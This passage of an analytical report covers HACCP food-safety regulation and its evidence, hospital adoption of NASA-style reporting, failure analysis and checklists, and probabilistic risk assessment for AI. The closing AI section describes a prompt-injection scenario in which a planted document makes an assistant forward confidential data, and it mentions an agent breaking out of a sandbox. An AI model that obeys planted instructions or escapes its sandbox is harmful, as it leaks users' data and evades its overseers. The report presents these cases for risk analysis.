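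| Take corrective action | Diverts underheated juice, holds any suspect bottles and repairs the fault |
| Verify | Calibrates the thermometer, reviews the logs and tests occasional samples |
| Keep records | Files the plan, the readings and every correction, by batch |

The critical limit should come from evidence about how fast heat kills the organism. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires juice processors to achieve a "5-log" reduction, which means dividing the number of dangerous organisms by 100,000. In a worked example in FDA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis and Initial Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1998), juice that starts with 1,000 organisms per gallon ends with 0.01, or one in every 100 gallons. At a constant temperature, the number of survivors is roughly:

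survivors = starting number × 10^(−t/D)

Here t is the heating time and D is the time needed to kill 90% of the organisms. If D is 1.2 seconds at 71°C, a 5-log reduction takes 5 × 1.2 = 6 seconds. If the pump runs 25% too fast, the juice gets only 4.8 seconds of heat, which gives a 4-log reduction and leaves ten times as many survivors. A flow meter would reveal the fault immediately, but a laboratory testing a few bottles would probably find nothing.

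Every HACCP plan has to fit its own production line. General Mills, for example, makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three North American plants and has a separate plan for each, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*.

### From a soup can to a federal rule

In March 1971, Pillsbury recalled a baby cereal because glass had fallen into a storage bin. The company's chief executive, Robert Keith, told Bauman that it must not happen again, and Bauman set out to use the space-food method in Pillsbury's ordinary factories. He also promoted it in April at the first National Conference on Food Protection, but other companies were slow to adopt it.

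That summer, Samuel Cochran of New York died of botulism after eating a bite or two of Bon Vivant canned soup, and his wife fell ill. Investigators found that Bon Vivant regularly undercooked its products and kept incomplete records. The FDA had not inspected the factory for four years. The agency had 250 food inspectors and generally reached each plant once every six years. Its commissioner told Congress that returning inspections to normal would take 1,500 more inspectors and an annual inspection budget of $85 million, up from $18 million.

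The canning industry then asked for regulation. The National Canners Association knew of only four deaths from botulism in commercially canned food since 1925, but more contaminated cans were making the news, and it feared that customers would stop buying canned food. Its petition to the FDA contained many of the ideas in HACCP. Some canners objected, and the American Shrimp Canners Association asked for the proposal to be withdrawn.

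The FDA paid Pillsbury to run a course. In September 1972, 16 inspectors started it with 11 days of lectures, then spent 10 days in Minnesota canning plants. In 1973, the FDA issued rules for low-acid canned foods such as vegetables and soups, the first regulatory use of HACCP. Inspectors could now read a year of production records instead of judging a factory by what they saw during a visit. One inspector found a Kansas cannery with hardly any records and no properly trained operators for its pressure cookers. The cannery shut down voluntarily at the FDA's request, and a month later it was keeping records and had booked its operators on a training course.

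The method then spread slowly. In 1985, two National Research Council reports recommended it, one of them for meat and poultry. In 1988, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which regulates meat, helped set up an expert committee that included Bauman. The committee endorsed HACCP in 1992, and Codex adopted guidelines for it in 1993. USDA inspectors still judged carcasses largely by sight, touch and smell, none of which can detect *E. coli*.

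In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill and killed four children (Weinroth, Belk and Belk, 2018, *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*). The chain hired a food scientist, David Theno, who introduced HACCP in its restaurants and made meat suppliers test their beef every 15 minutes during processing. Ross-Nazzal puts the extra cost at a penny per pound of beef. USDA proposed a HACCP rule for meat and poultry in 1995 and finalized it in 1996.

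The FDA issued its seafood rule in 1995, and a US seafood inspection official told Food Quality & Safety that the rule was the model for the agency's later HACCP rules. The next one covered juice. In 1996, unpasteurised apple juice made at least 66 people ill with *E. coli*, according to the FDA's account in the Federal Register, and a child died. Victims of contaminated juice and their families pressed for action through Safe Tables Our Priority (1999), whose January 1999 comment on the FDA's juice proposals was its fifth. The final rule, FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001), made the method compulsory for juice processors. A 2011 law extended similar duties to most other food companies under the FDA, with the last required to comply by 2018.

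### What drove adoption

Disasters largely explain when regulators adopted HACCP. Experts recommended it for meat in 1985 and no rule followed, but regulators proposed one within two years of the 1993 outbreak. Disasters do not explain the choice of method, since Congress could have responded to the 1971 botulism cases by paying for 1,500 more inspectors to make the same brief visits as before.

HACCP was available as an alternative because Bauman had kept working on it. He persuaded few companies in April 1971, but by the time the canners and the FDA needed a plan, Pillsbury had a tested method and people who could teach it. Training then made enforcement practical for a small agency. By 1977, about 10,000 people, in addition to the inspectors, had attended FDA-approved canning courses.

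Legal requirements mattered most for companies that would not have adopted HACCP voluntarily. According to an FDA official in 1974, some canneries had no real quality control until a HACCP inspection. Ocean Spray adopted HACCP for all its products when the FDA began to require it for juice. But Pillsbury and Jack in the Box adopted it without a law requiring them to, and Stier and Sperber argue that global food companies spread HACCP largely on their own initiative. Large customers could also require it. In 2008, Walmart began to require its suppliers to meet private food-safety standards that include HACCP.

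The method also had to be simple enough for other food producers to use. *Standardising through concepts* (Demortain, 2007) credits scientific experts with turning particular factory practices into a universal concept, which governments then translated into tools for users. A producer of canned beans could not have copied Pillsbury's instructions for a space meal, but it could apply the same principles to its own production line. Because these causes worked together, we cannot know whether the method would have become regulation without Bauman or without the botulism.

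### Did it reduce illness?

The canning rules are almost impossible to evaluate by counting deaths. Four people died between 1925 and 1971, less than one per decade on average, so even if the rules had done nothing, a decade with no deaths would have had about a 42% chance of happening. The FDA could measure compliance more easily. Between 1973 and 1977, its inspectors found fewer factories with major or critical departures from the rules, which is encouraging but does not show how many illnesses the rules prevented.

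The juice rule offers better evidence. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* (Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe, 2008) lists 21 outbreaks reported to the CDC, with 1,366 illnesses. Outbreaks averaged 2.0 a year in 1995–98, 2.3 in 1999–2001 and 1.5 in 2002–05, when the rule was coming into force.

This fall could easily be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed constant, there would be about a 31% chance that six or fewer of the 21 outbreaks would happen in the last four of the 11 years. Reported illnesses rose from an average of about 118 a year before 2002 to 136 a year afterwards. But the CDC began seeking reports more actively in 1998, which probably raised the later counts.

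The individual outbreaks are more informative than the averages. Vojdani and colleagues checked whether the rule covered each producer and whether the producer had followed it.

| Year | Juice | People ill | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Apple cider, Maine | 3 | Exempt, because campers made it for themselves |
| 2003 | Apple cider, Ohio | 144 | Covered, but the ozone treatment was too weak |
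| 2003 | Apple juice, Ohio | 10 | Complied, and contamination probably happened in a classroom |
| 2004 | Apple cider, New York | 213 | Exempt, because the orchard sold only to consumers |
| 2005 | Orange juice, 23 states | 152 | Had a validated HACCP plan but did not follow it |
| 2005 | Mixed juice, Illinois | 21 | Covered, but compliance unknown |

Of the 543 people who fell ill, 94% drank juice from producers that were exempt from the rule (216 people) or broke it (296). In the only outbreak where the producer is known to have complied, investigators found no fault in production. This suggests that the required controls work when companies apply them, although six outbreaks are a small sample and a count of outbreaks leaves out companies that ignored the rule without making anyone ill.

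A later study reached a more favourable estimate. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used CDC data from 1998 to 2008 and a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in juice illnesses − change in illnesses from comparison foods

If juice illnesses fell by 50 a year while illnesses from similar foods rose by 100, the rule's estimated effect would be a reduction of 150 a year. The method removes changes that affect all foods equally, such as better detection, but it assumes that without the rule, juice would have followed the same trend as the comparison foods. Minor and Parrett estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compare well with its costs.

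That is a surprisingly large effect, since Vojdani and colleagues' figures imply only about 210 reported illnesses a year in 1999–2001, the worst of their three periods. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Minor and Parrett looked at "juice-bearing products", while Vojdani and colleagues left out lemonade, punch and other mixed drinks. The estimate may also include illnesses that would have occurred if juice had followed the trend in other foods. Any such estimate can also depend heavily on whether a large outbreak, such as one in 1999 that made 398 people ill, falls before or after the rule.

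Even a correct estimate of the juice rule's effect would not show how much of it was due to HACCP. The FDA had required warning labels on untreated juice since 1998, and FDA (2001) describes education programmes planned alongside the HACCP rule. Some producers may have started to pasteurise to avoid the label or another damaging outbreak. The rule also combined HACCP's management method with the 5-log standard, and a law requiring only the 5-log reduction might have prevented many of the same illnesses.

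The evidence for meat is weaker. Weinroth and colleagues cite a USDA estimate that HACCP had reduced foodborne illness in the United States by 20% by 2003, but they do not explain how USDA separated the effect of HACCP from the effects of other changes. USDA's 1995 proposal combined HACCP plans with new sanitation procedures and salmonella testing. Restaurants were also changing their purchasing after the Jack in the Box outbreak.

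Outbreak numbers are hard to compare over time because surveillance has improved. Jenny Scott of the FDA told NASA that industry became better at preventing outbreaks while the CDC became better at finding them. Between the 1990s and the early 2000s, the number of known salmonella outbreaks generally rose, but the number of confirmed cases in those outbreaks fell.

Regulators sometimes avoid the problem by calculating how much a rule would have to achieve to justify its costs. FDA estimated that its later rule on preventive controls would cover its costs if it prevented about 157,000 illnesses a year, or 17% of the relevant total. This calculation helps test whether a rule is plausible, but it is not evidence that the rule prevented that many illnesses.

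### Objections and replies

Some foods have no step that eliminates the hazard. NASA could reject any food without an adequate control point, but a government can't ban raw chicken for carrying salmonella. Dean Cliver, a food-safety professor, argues in IFT's *HACCP Is Dead* that regulators got around this by redefining a critical control point as a step that reduces a hazard to an acceptable level. He thinks this turned HACCP into a "hollow acronym". For raw ground beef and poultry, he recommends irradiation, which he considers the only option certain to kill the bacteria. He blames activists for keeping it out of shops.

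Cliver is right that the label now covers very different levels of protection. But the line between eliminating and reducing a hazard is less sharp than he suggests, since the 5-log standard for juice is itself a reduction, by a factor of 100,000. That known reduction supports a claim about safety. Spraying a carcass with an antimicrobial supports one only if someone has measured how many bacteria survive.

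Stier and Sperber accept that farms and home kitchens lack definitive controls like pasteurisation. In response, they point to prerequisite programmes, the basic hygiene and maintenance that a producer needs before HACCP can work, such as cleaning equipment and keeping raw food away from cooked food. They attribute most failures at companies with HACCP to poor sanitation and similar lapses rather than to defects in HACCP itself. Defenders of HACCP could use this argument to excuse almost any failure, but it also gives inspectors something specific to check. FDA's *Juice HACCP Regulator Training* tells them a company must have these programmes in place before it can develop a HACCP plan.

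A company can also have a validated plan and still fail to control the hazard, as the orange juice producer in the 2005 outbreak did. An earlier case shows that even following a plan may not be enough. In 2000, 88 people caught salmonella from orange juice from a plant with a validated 5-log process. The plant treated the outside of the whole fruit, then sent the juice elsewhere for mixing and bottling, so later contamination could go untreated. Verification is supposed to catch both problems. The FDA trains its inspectors to do their own hazard analysis before reviewing the company's, and then to check whether staff are carrying out the plan. This is a better safeguard than checking that every form is signed, but it takes more time and skill.

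Small companies find compliance harder to afford. According to a 1980 study for the FDA, canneries had spent $85 million, an average of $102,000 each, to comply with the 1973 rules. This was less than 1% of the value of the industry's shipments, but smaller plants tended to spend more than large ones, and some went out of business. Cost and training are also obstacles in poorer countries. Weinroth and colleagues cite a survey, published in 2006, in which only 7% of more than 100 food businesses in Ankara had implemented HACCP. In Mexico, poultry plants that had adopted it named the cost of equipment as the greatest barrier.

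Regulators have responded by giving small companies more time, help or exemptions. The FDA phased in the juice rule over three years, with small businesses last, and exempted producers that sell only directly to consumers. The exemption spared these producers the expense, but it also covered the New York orchard that made 213 people ill. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard analysis approaches for certain small retail establishments* (2017) offers an alternative for shops such as butchers and bakeries, which stay within the system but use ready-made descriptions of their processes and rely mainly on prerequisite programmes instead of writing a hazard analysis from scratch.

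## Why do borrowed reporting systems and checklists work in some hospitals and not in others?

Hospitals began borrowing safety methods from aviation and spaceflight in the late 1990s. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest health system, opened a National Center for Patient Safety that year. Its director, James Bagian, was a doctor and former astronaut who worked on the investigations of both shuttle accidents. The VA copied NASA's near-miss reporting system, adapted failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for hospitals, and trained surgical teams in methods used by flight crews. Some of these methods succeeded, while others were little used.

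### How the aviation reporting system works

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. As Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, United quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

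The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in May 1975, but it could fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gave them a good reason not to report. In April 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), in which reports go to NASA instead. NASA does not regulate airlines, so it has no interest in punishing anyone.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew choose whether to report, and the FAA gives them an incentive. It can still find that someone broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists:

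- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may call the reporter for details, which they could not do if the report were anonymous. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter and return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. NASA destroys the original and puts the most useful reports in a public database.

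If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair. For example, after a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter where pilots can read what their colleagues have reported.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023 and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. They also reveal little about how safe flying is. For example, reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

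### The copy for veterans' hospitals

The VA asked NASA for advice in 1997, and in May 2000 the two agencies agreed to create a Patient Safety Reporting System (PSRS). The national rollout began in spring 2002. NASA again received the reports, removed the names and returned the identification strip. Connell's *Patient Safety Reporting System Workshops* (2002) describes a patient who needed 2 mg of morphine. The pharmacy had run out of that dose and sent 4 mg with a note to discard half. The staff member who collected the drug missed the note and noticed the double dose only at the bedside.

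Few people used the PSRS. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009) counted about 750 reports in fiscal years 2002 to 2007, at a cost of more than $11 million, or nearly $15,000 per report. Chase and McCarthy's *Sustaining a Culture of Safety in the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs* gives a lower total of about 500, compared with some 700,000 in the VA's internal system. Both counts are tiny for an organisation with almost 200,000 staff.

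Bagian took the low number as a good sign. He had expected some staff to be too frightened to report internally, and concluded that most of them trusted the VA after all. But many staff may simply not have known about the NASA system. For *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), GAO, the federal auditor, interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four VA facilities. Only 51% had heard of the system, even counting those who recognised it after an explanation.

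The VA also offered a weaker incentive to report than the FAA. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA may avoid losing their licence. The VA promised only that it would not use a PSRS report in disciplinary action, so a nurse who filed one could still be penalised if managers learned of the error some other way.

The original system also gave rival airlines a shared channel for reporting near misses, which they had lacked. Rival AI developers may lack one too. The VA did not have this problem because it was a single organisation that already collected reports from all its hospitals and could send them alerts. VA staff could also investigate internal reports, but NASA's confidentiality rules kept them from tracing external ones. Chase and McCarthy report that the VA found internal reports more detailed and easier to act on.

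In June 2009, the inspector general suggested that the VA consider eliminating PSRS because staff could already use several confidential hotlines. Chase and McCarthy report that the VA then ended its contract with NASA to cut costs. Their account is undated but appears to be from about 2010. NASA's *Program Overview* still lists the system as available to public and private hospitals by prior arrangement.

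Hospitals kept the idea of protecting reporters after the contract ended. VA and military hospitals now share an internal system that lets staff withhold their names, according to the Military Health System's *Patient Safety Reporting Amazon Web Services* (2026). This is cheaper than hiring a neutral operator, but investigators cannot call an anonymous reporter to ask what happened.

### Trust at four facilities

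GAO's interviewers also asked staff at four facilities whether they felt safe reporting to their own managers. The answers varied greatly between facilities, even though all had the same national policy.

Near-miss reports had been rare at one facility. Its leaders held more than a hundred small staff meetings, where they described a plane crash that might not have happened if the first officer had challenged the captain, and told nurses to challenge doctors in the same way. They also gave a $4 cafeteria voucher to anyone who reported a near miss, and a plate of cookies to the unit with the best report of the month. Staff filed 240 reports in the next six months. It is unclear whether the meetings or the rewards mattered more, because the leaders introduced them together.

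At another facility, many staff feared punishment, and one described "a culture of back-stabbing". It was the least trusting of the four facilities, yet it had carried out the most root cause analyses, 54 in four years. In a root cause analysis, a small team investigates why an event happened and how to change the system so that it is harder to repeat. An official who judged the facilities by the number of completed analyses would have ranked this one first.

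A third facility had the opposite problem. Staff trusted one another, but few knew about the programme. The manager who supervised its patient safety staff did not realise that the VA required them to report near misses. Training might have solved this, but it would probably have done little for the staff who feared punishment.

GAO interviewed only about 20 clinicians at each of the four facilities, too few for precise comparisons. The VA had also recommended three of the facilities as well managed, so conditions elsewhere may have been worse.

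Even a well-investigated report may not lead to effective changes. The VA's safety centre reviewed a sample of the actions that teams proposed after root cause analyses between 2004 and 2008, and rated 52% of them as weak and 23% as strong. On the VA's scale, removing a dangerous drug from the ward is a strong action, while retraining staff or telling them to be careful is a weak one because it relies on people remembering. The inspector general also found that many facilities did not consistently carry out the actions or check whether they worked.

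### Failure analysis for hospitals

Reports reveal hazards only after something has gone wrong or nearly has. The VA's safety centre created Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA) to find hazards earlier, combining FMEA with ideas from HACCP, the food-safety method. A team of staff from different professions draws a flow chart of a process, such as giving a blood transfusion, and lists how each step could fail and why.

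The Risk Priority Number in ordinary FMEA is usually the product of three scores out of ten, and it can produce odd rankings. For example, a fatal drug mix-up might score 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 3 for detection, which gives 60. A form that often arrives late might score 3, 8 and 4, which gives 96 and ranks it above the fatal mix-up.

HFMEA uses only severity and probability, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The team reads the resulting hazard score from a table, as the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* explains. A decision tree replaces the rest of the calculation:

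1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If so, go to question 3.
2. If not, would a failure at this one step cause the whole process to fail or harm someone? If it would not, stop.
3. Does an effective control already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that staff would notice it in time? If so, stop. If not, the team must act.

GAO describes a nurse who reached into a drawer for liquid Tylenol and found similarly packaged concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill. A team might rate this hazard 4 for severity and 2 for probability, for a score of 4 × 2 = 8. If the labels look alike and the ward has no control that would catch the error, the team has to act. A late form might score 1 × 4 = 4, and the team could drop it unless the process depended on it. For the same reason, the team would keep a fatal failure that it considered very unlikely, which would score only 4 × 1 = 4,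 if the process depended on that step.

The scores are still judgements, and a four-point scale discards detail, as NASA's risk matrices do. But a ward team can learn the method without training in reliability engineering. American hospitals also had an outside reason to try some form of risk assessment, because their accrediting body required each one to assess at least one high-risk process a year.

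The simplification did not go far enough for some users. Patient safety staff told the VA's inspector general that HFMEA and root cause analysis were both "overly cumbersome". The inspector general found no sign that the VA periodically checked whether these methods needed revision. In January 2021, the VHA National Center for Patient Safety published a shorter companion guide, *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*. Hospitals have clearly adopted HFMEA, but that does not show that it has made patients safer.

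### Two results for the surgical checklist

Researchers have measured the effects of surgical checklists on patients much more directly. WHO published a 19-item checklist in 2008, drawing partly on the checklists that pilots use. It has the surgical team pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm basic facts aloud, such as the patient's identity and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

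In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that deaths fell by almost half after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. Five years later, Urbach and colleagues reported in the same journal that deaths did not change significantly after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced such checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
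| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Reason for adoption | Hospitals joined a research project | The province made hospitals publish their checklist use |
| Source of outcome data | Data collectors working for the study | Routine health records |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect a fall in deaths like the one in 2009. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving but not a smaller benefit. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations.

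Neither study had a control group, so what looks like the checklist's effect in either one could have come from other changes. This is a greater concern for the 2009 study, because staff knew that researchers were watching and may have taken more care. Its hospitals also started with very different death rates. The rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four sites in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer ones, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals were more like those in richer countries and had less room to improve.

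The studies also differed in how much they showed about actual use of the checklist. The 2009 study checked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterwards. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance as nearly perfect. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because many teams were not really using it.

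Russ and colleagues watched surgical teams at five English hospitals and reported in 2015 that the teams checked about two-thirds of the checklist items on average. At least one team member was missing in more than 40% of cases, and in more than 70% the team did not properly stop to listen.

Leape's explanation is plausible, but supporters of any failed method can say that people did not use it properly. Studies with comparison groups offer a better test. At two Norwegian hospitals, Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical specialties began using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could be due to chance.

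The VA combined checklists with training adapted from crew resource management, a NASA approach that teaches cockpit crews to expect errors and speak up about them. Each hospital's operating rooms closed during training so that everyone from surgeons to technicians could attend. Each team then agreed on its own checklist for briefings before surgery and debriefings afterwards. Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at 34 that had not yet had the training.

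This result is encouraging, but the VA did not choose at random which hospitals to train. The trained hospitals began with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15 in the other group, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the trained hospitals' larger fall may therefore have been a return to normal after a bad year.

These studies suggest that a checklist can reduce complications when teams use it as a reason to talk to each other. The evidence that it reduces deaths is weaker, particularly in hospitals where few patients die from surgery. Requiring hospitals to report compliance may lead them to file reports but change little else.

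### Michigan and England

Doctors often give intensive-care patients drugs through a catheter in a large vein, and the catheter can carry bacteria into the blood. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues asked staff in intensive care units to follow five steps: wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin where possible, and remove catheters as soon as patients no longer need them.

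Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day, so the rate accounts for exposure, unlike a count of infections. The study had no control group, but other researchers later found that deaths among older intensive-care patients fell faster in Michigan than in the surrounding region.

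England then tried to repeat the result in a programme called Matching Michigan, which covered nearly all of its intensive care units. Groups of units started at different times, so researchers could compare those that had received the training with those still waiting. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's final rate (Bion et al., 2013). But infections were already falling before units received the training, and the decline did not speed up afterwards. Infections patients picked up before reaching intensive care fell too.

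The programme therefore cannot explain much of the improvement. England had been running national campaigns against hospital infections for years, and many units already followed some of the five steps. If the Michigan study had used England's staggered design, its result might also have looked less dramatic.

Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied how both programmes worked in practice and concluded that the "simple checklist" in popular accounts of Michigan was only a small part of the programme. Units joined voluntarily, through a network that included their peers and clinicians they respected. Hospital leaders stocked chlorhexidine and put supplies on a single cart, which made the steps easier to follow. Nurses had permission to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Staff regularly saw their own infection rates and came to see infections as preventable.

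In England, the researchers visited 19 units. Many staff saw the programme as one more demand from the government after years of infection targets, and some believed they had already solved the problem. The programme made a large difference in a few places, usually where local leaders used it to pursue a goal they already had.

The researchers also found that units counted infections differently. Some took blood samples more readily than others, and units disagreed about whether the catheter had caused an infection. The researchers found little evidence of deliberate cheating, but a unit that looked harder for infections could appear more dangerous than one that rarely tested. The rates were more useful for following one unit over time than for ranking units.

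### Conditions for a successful transfer

Implementation research studies why organisations do or do not put a proven method into practice. In 2009, researchers at the VA and elsewhere published a widely used guide, the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research. It covers the method itself, the outside environment, the organisation, the people involved and how they introduce the method. The framework is broad enough to fit almost any result, so the hospital cases help narrow it down.

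A borrowed method has to solve a problem that its users recognise. Chase and McCarthy report that VA surgeons' initial objections to standard checklists faded once the surgeons saw that briefings prevented delays from blunt instruments or missing blood supplies. This gave them an immediate reason to keep using the checklists, even if they never saw one prevent a death.

Local adaptation seems to help, within limits. Bagian let each VA hospital write its own checklist because he thought staff would accept it more readily and find it more useful. Michigan's units could decide how to organise their work, but not whether to clean the skin with chlorhexidine. Planners need to know which parts of a method produce the benefit before letting people change it. PSRS copied the aviation system's forms and procedures almost exactly, but left out the waiver of penalties that gave pilots a personal reason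 to report.

GAO's interviews provide the best evidence on leadership. The researchers asked staff open questions about what made them trust one another and feel comfortable reporting, then counted the themes in the answers. Leadership came up 47 times and communication 38 times, ahead of professional values (23) and how tasks passed between teams (12). These are staff opinions, but they fit the rise in reports at the facility whose leaders held the meetings.

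Staff also wanted to know what happened to their reports, but only one of the four facilities routinely told people which changes had followed. The nurse who found the potassium chloride received a voucher and later saw a poster about the two drugs, but still wondered whether anyone had warned other hospitals. The VA's safety managers said they were often too busy to give feedback.

Clinicians were also short of time. Safety managers at two facilities struggled to find doctors to join root cause analyses, which could take several weeks. One facility solved this by making doctors take turns. Across all four facilities, only 35% of the clinicians GAO interviewed had taken part in one, although the VA was relying on these analyses to change clinicians' attitudes.

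The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from researchers who already knew which programmes had succeeded, and successful organisations may have had better leaders and more time from the start. An organisation can learn more by measuring use and trust at each site as it introduces a method. The VA surveyed its staff about safety culture in 2000, but many hospitals ignored the instruction to choose respondents at random. The VA also did not ask staff whether they knew about near-miss reporting, so it could not tell which hospitals needed training and which had staff who were afraid to report.

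## Can aerospace risk calculation be applied to AI security?

Researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI and tried related calculations on cyberattacks, but they have had almost no outcomes to check the results against. Hospitals could count deaths before and after they introduced a checklist, but the catastrophes that AI developers most want to prevent have never happened.

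### The case for risk models

Most safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that these frameworks don't measure the risk itself. A developer that adds a safeguard therefore cannot tell how much it has reduced the risk, or whether that is enough. Test scores also leave out who would use an ability, how often and against which targets. For example, an AI that writes excellent malware adds little risk if everyone with access to it can already do the same.

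Their alternative is a risk model, a calculation that gives a probability to each step between an AI system's abilities and a harm. Murray and colleagues published one in December 2025 alongside two companion papers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one of these companions, by Touzet and colleagues, as recommending firm guarantees against a few wholly unacceptable events and probabilities for everything else.

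Perhaps the best argument for using numbers is that they show where people disagree. If two experts each estimate every step, they can find the step on which they differ and look for evidence about it. A shared word such as "serious" would hide that difference. Estimating each step is useful even if the final total is wrong.

### How "PRA for AI" works

The most direct adaptation of the aerospace method comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, where Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a framework and a spreadsheet workbook for applying it. NASA's analysts begin with a list of parts. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, so assessors begin with a list of the system's properties, or "aspects", instead. These fall into four groups:

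- Capabilities, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology.
- Affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act, such as an internet connection.
- Impact domains, the areas where harm could occur, such as public infrastructure or people's privacy.

To find hazards, assessors take one aspect of the system at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and consider what harm would become possible. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, as when an agent breaks out of a sandbox. They also look for harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people did want, as when an agent deletes the wrong backup. More thorough versions of the assessment also cover combinations of aspects. For example, logical reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and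 privileged access to a network may each be tolerable alone but together allow a system to plan a sophisticated attack.

Assessors next trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that adds outside documents to its reference material. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. When a user later asks a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to the attacker. Assessors work forwards from the aspect, as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They can also record how the harm might spread, for example because many organisations may use similar AI models and so suffer the same failure.

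The third stage is estimation. Assessors place the severity of each outcome on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level one, where the top level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 and the bottom level covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. They break the likelihood into steps, each conditional on the one before:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

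If those three probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2, the chance of harm is 0.009, or 0.9%. Test results can help estimate the probability of a step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would consider how closely the test resembled real conditions, then treat the result as partial evidence about the chance of misuse.

The wide bands reflect real uncertainty, but that uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose they can place each of the three probabilities only within a factor of ten, at 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 1. The product could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, a thousandfold range.

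Finally, a table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The main output is a report card with the highest risk level found in each group of aspects. It comes with a matrix showing the number of scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and a log of the assumptions and evidence behind every estimate. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates and use the highest remaining estimate.

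Reporting the highest level keeps a single alarming scenario from being averaged away. However, it does not add risks together, so a system with fifty scenarios at level 7 gets the same headline grade as a system with one, and a reader has to consult the matrix to see the difference. If each team uses its highest estimate, a larger team will also tend to give the same system a higher grade, because it is more likely to include a pessimist. Pessimism at every step can compound, as it probably did in the Apollo estimate.

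The framework has had little testing. Experts in established risk fields reviewed drafts, liked the way it breaks scenarios into steps, and suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. The workbook described in the paper was an alpha version in its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues leave measuring the consistency of assessments to future studies and warn that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but their endorsement is not independent because Wisakanto co-wrote their paper.

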